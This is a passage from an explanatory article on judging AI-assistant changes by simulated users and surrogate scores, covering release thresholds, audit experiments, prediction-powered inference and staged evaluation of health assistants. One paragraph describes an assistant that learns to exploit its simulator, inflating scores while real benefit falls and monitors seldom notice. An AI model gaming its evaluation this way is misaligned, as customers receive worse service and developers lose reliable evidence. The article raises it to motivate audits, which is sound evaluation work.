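with a standard deviation of 0.216 points around it. The slope is small because real effects in this example are much smaller than effects on the score. A measured gain of 2.94 points gives a prediction of 0.277, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero. A normal distribution has 10 percent of its area below that point, so the rule releases changes that gain at least 2.94 points. By the same calculation it rejects those that lose at least 3.02 points, and everything in between goes to a test with people. The release limit is the surrogate threshold effect from medicine, applied to a single new change.

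Even with a fairly good surrogate, most changes still need a test:

| True R² | Release above | Released | Rejected | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

A change exactly at the limit has a 10 percent risk of failing to help. Most released changes are above the limit, so with an R² of 0.6, only 4.9 percent of all released changes fail to help.

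Suppose the refund shop's past changes had followed this pattern. Its new version gained 8 points, but the shop ran only 200 conversations per version. If chance affects the two sets independently, the gain has a standard error of about 4.4 points, which raises the release limit to about 16 points. The new version has about a 24 percent chance of not helping real customers, so the rule requires a test before release. The shop could lower the limit cheaply by running more simulated conversations.

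The rule has weaknesses that more conversations won't fix. It limits how often a released change makes things worse, but it treats a tiny loss the same as a disastrous one. Staff can also undermine it by revising a version until its score just clears the limit, because released changes then cluster where the risk is highest.

A record that mixes two groups of changes is even more dangerous. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a fifth of the changes came from a hidden second group in which the score predicted the outcome poorly. The method estimated the overall R² at 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33. But 26 percent of the changes it released failed to help, although the developer had accepted a risk of 10 percent.

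### The headline experiments

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that used to show visitors different headlines for the same article and count the clicks. He removed tests with faulty randomisation or too few views and kept one comparison from each of the rest, which left 183 experiments. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each headline five times for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The surrogate effect was the difference between two headlines' ratings, and the real effect was the difference in clicks.

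The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise had reduced the observed value only to about 68 percent of the true one, so measurement error was not the main reason the relation was weak. Because it was so weak, the rule would have released a headline only if it gained 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes went to a test with people.

This is the right behaviour for a rule with a useless surrogate, but it is weak evidence about simulated users, because the model in the experiments only rated headlines and never played a reader. Schultzberg also chose a rating that was unlikely to predict clicks, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding the point of the story. A rating of how curious the headline makes people might have predicted them better.

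### How the rule hides its failures

Once a developer starts using such a rule, the developer stops collecting the evidence that would show whether the rule works. In the example with limits of 2.94 and −3.02 points, the developer measures real outcomes only for changes that score between those limits. If a change gains 5 points, the developer releases it to customers without comparing its real outcomes with those of the old version.

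Schultzberg proves that the remaining data cannot reveal a failure confined to the released changes. The results in the tested range could look exactly the same whether none, some or all of the released changes are useless or harmful. A developer could extend the line fitted to moderate changes, but this assumes that large gains follow the same relation. Meta's experiments give reason to doubt that assumption, since its classifier was least reliable when score differences were largest.

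Large simulated gains can also come from an assistant that has learned to exploit its simulator. Schultzberg simulated a company that considered 150 changes in each period and applied the rule with a 10 percent limit. From the seventh period on, any true gain in the score beyond 2 points reduced the real benefit. The company kept releasing about 19 changes a period, and 31 percent of them failed to help. A statistical monitor of the ordinary tests with people detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of runs.

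Schultzberg's remedy is the audit experiment, in which the company randomly selects some of the changes it would otherwise release without a test and runs a randomised experiment on them. It can do this during the release by keeping a small share of customers on the old version, so the audit doesn't delay the release. In the example, audited releases are expected to raise the outcome by 0.38 points on average. If they fall well short, the company should stop releasing changes on simulated evidence.

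When the simulated company audited 40 percent of its releases, it detected the failure in 96 percent of runs, typically after three and a half periods. Using the audits as an alarm reduced the number of useless or harmful releases after the failure began from 59 to 23 per run. When the company only added the audit results to its records and recalculated the limits, it still made 31 such releases.

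The releases to audit have to be chosen at random. If staff audited only the releases they doubted, they would learn little about the ones they trusted. They can check rejected changes the same way, although some customers would then get a version that probably serves them worse. Without checks on rejected changes, a developer would never learn that its simulated customers undervalue, for example, an assistant that explains refusals at length.

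Auditing a sample of changes is weaker than the FDA's requirement, which applies to every drug with accelerated approval. Sampling still makes sense for software because a company may release dozens of similar changes, and a failure in one audited change is evidence about the rest. A company can also restore an old version within hours, whereas Genentech's appeal alone kept bevacizumab's approval in place for 11 months.

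Audits still need many customers. To reach the standard error of 0.3 points in Schultzberg's example, an audit needs about 93,000 customers if they are split evenly between the old and new versions. If only a tenth stay on the old version, it needs about 260,000, although fewer of them miss the improvement (26,000 instead of 47,000). The simulated company ran about eight audits per period and needed roughly 27 audits to notice the failure. The refund shop, with its twenty changes, could not run that many and would be safer testing every important change directly.

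### Correcting many simulated conversations with a few human ones

A shop that can afford a few hundred conversations with people can use them to correct its simulated results. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It needs a large set of tasks with simulated users and a random sample of those tasks that people have also done. The estimate of the success rate with people is

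simulated mean on all tasks + (human mean − simulated mean) on the shared tasks.

Suppose that the refund assistant succeeds in 78 percent of its simulated conversations overall. On 200 tasks that both people and simulators have done, it succeeds with 63 percent of people and 77 percent of simulated customers. The corrected estimate is

0.78 + (0.63 − 0.77) = 0.64.

The simulated results are 14 points too optimistic, and the correction removes this error even if we don't know its cause. On average over repeated samples, the corrected estimate is right even if the simulators are very inaccurate.

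Rearranging the sum gives 0.63 + (0.78 − 0.77) = 0.64, so the simulators contribute little here. The 63 percent comes from people, and the simulated conversations add only one point by showing that the 200 sampled tasks were slightly harder than the full set.

What the shop hopes to gain is precision. With S for simulated and H for human results, N simulated tasks and n shared ones, the squared standard error is approximately

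Var(S) / N + Var(H − S) / n.

With people alone, the variance of the estimate would be Var(H) / n. The simulated conversations therefore help only if the difference H − S varies less from task to task than H does, which requires simulated and real customers to succeed on the same tasks. The results below assume the shop has 5,000 simulated tasks.

| Correlation between human and simulated success | Standard error | Worth this many conversations with people |
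|---|---|---|
| People alone | 3.4 points | 200 |
| 0.6 | 2.9 points | 270 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 points | 180 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 points | 140 |

Below a correlation of about 0.44, the shop would do better to ignore the simulators. A refinement avoids this problem by multiplying the simulated adjustment (0.78 − 0.77) by a weight that shrinks towards zero as the correlation weakens. With the best weight, the 200 conversations are as informative as about 300 at a correlation of 0.6, but only about 208 at 0.2. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients did not predict which scenarios people would find hard when naming conditions, so the method would add almost no information in a case like theirs.

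The correction also doesn't help when people have already done every task. Zhou and colleagues had people and simulators do the same 165 τ-bench tasks, which is the kind of paired data the correction needs. But for those 165 tasks, the simulated means cancel, so the corrected estimate is just the human mean. The pairs would become useful if a developer wrote many more tasks of the same kind and ran them only in simulation.

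The main mistake to avoid in release decisions is reusing an old correction. Suppose simulated success rises from 78 percent with the old version to 86 percent with the new one, and the shop subtracts from both the 14 points it measured with the old version. The estimates become 64 and 72 percent, so the difference is still 8 points. To correct the difference, the shop has to test both versions with real people. Even then, 200 conversations per version would leave a standard error of 4 to 5 points at correlations of about 0.4, which is far too large to detect a gain of one or two points.

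*Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in medicine. An AI model might predict a patient's risk of heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity made before and after treatment, and the change in predicted risk would serve as the surrogate. Without any observed outcomes, this works only if the recordings capture the treatment's entire effect on risk, which nobody can check from the recordings alone. Where researchers cannot justify such assumptions, Dean and colleagues use prediction-powered inference with a small number of real outcomes.

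The correction is only as good as the human results it uses. If participants play customers and a program does the scoring, the corrected figure estimates the automatic reward with role-playing participants, and doesn't measure whether customers with broken kettles got what they needed.

### Staged evaluation of health assistants

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which human evidence to collect first. It divides the assumptions behind a benchmark into two kinds. Task assumptions are about the conversation, for example that patients describe their symptoms as completely as the test does. A developer can check these with a sample of real conversations. Outcome assumptions are about what happens as a result, for example that patients follow the advice, and checking them requires data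 on people's decisions or health.

Raman and colleagues illustrate the division between task assumptions and outcome assumptions with Bean and colleagues' trial of medical advice. In that trial, models on their own named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, while people who used them did so in 34 percent. The models' figure fell to 83 percent with descriptions in patients' own words, and to 64 percent with a conversation over several messages. Raman and colleagues attribute the drop from 95 to 64 percent to task assumptions and the drop from 64 to 34 percent to outcome assumptions.

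A better benchmark could therefore have revealed only about half of the problem. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients scored 60.7 percent, close to the 64 percent that remains after accounting for the task assumptions. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that simulated patients reproduce some of the difficulty of the conversation and little of what goes wrong when people decide what to believe.

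The exact split is less reliable than the general point. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the 12 points for wording and 19 for conversation could change if the analysts relaxed the assumptions in a different order. The numbers also come from one trial, with models from 2024.

Their procedure begins with a BenchmarkCard, a document in which the benchmark's designers state who wrote the test cases, whether each case contains all the necessary information, and what counts as success. A developer compares these answers with the intended use, collects real conversations, and fixes any large drop in performance they reveal. The developer then ranks the assumptions about outcomes by importance and tests the serious ones in behavioural studies or randomised trials. Collecting the cheaper evidence first avoids an expensive trial of an assistant that cannot yet interpret patients' messages.

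Raman and colleagues say that practitioners can safely deploy once the remaining drop is small enough. This is too confident for a health assistant, because a small study can easily miss a rare harm, and a test of one version doesn't establish how patients will respond to the next. Raman and colleagues also have not yet tested whether BenchmarkCards improve anyone's decisions.

The refund shop could follow the same order at modest cost. It could first compare its simulated customers' messages with a few hundred real ones, then have people try the new version, then give it to a random tenth of customers. A week later, it would ask customers on both versions, including those who had not written again, whether they had received their refunds.
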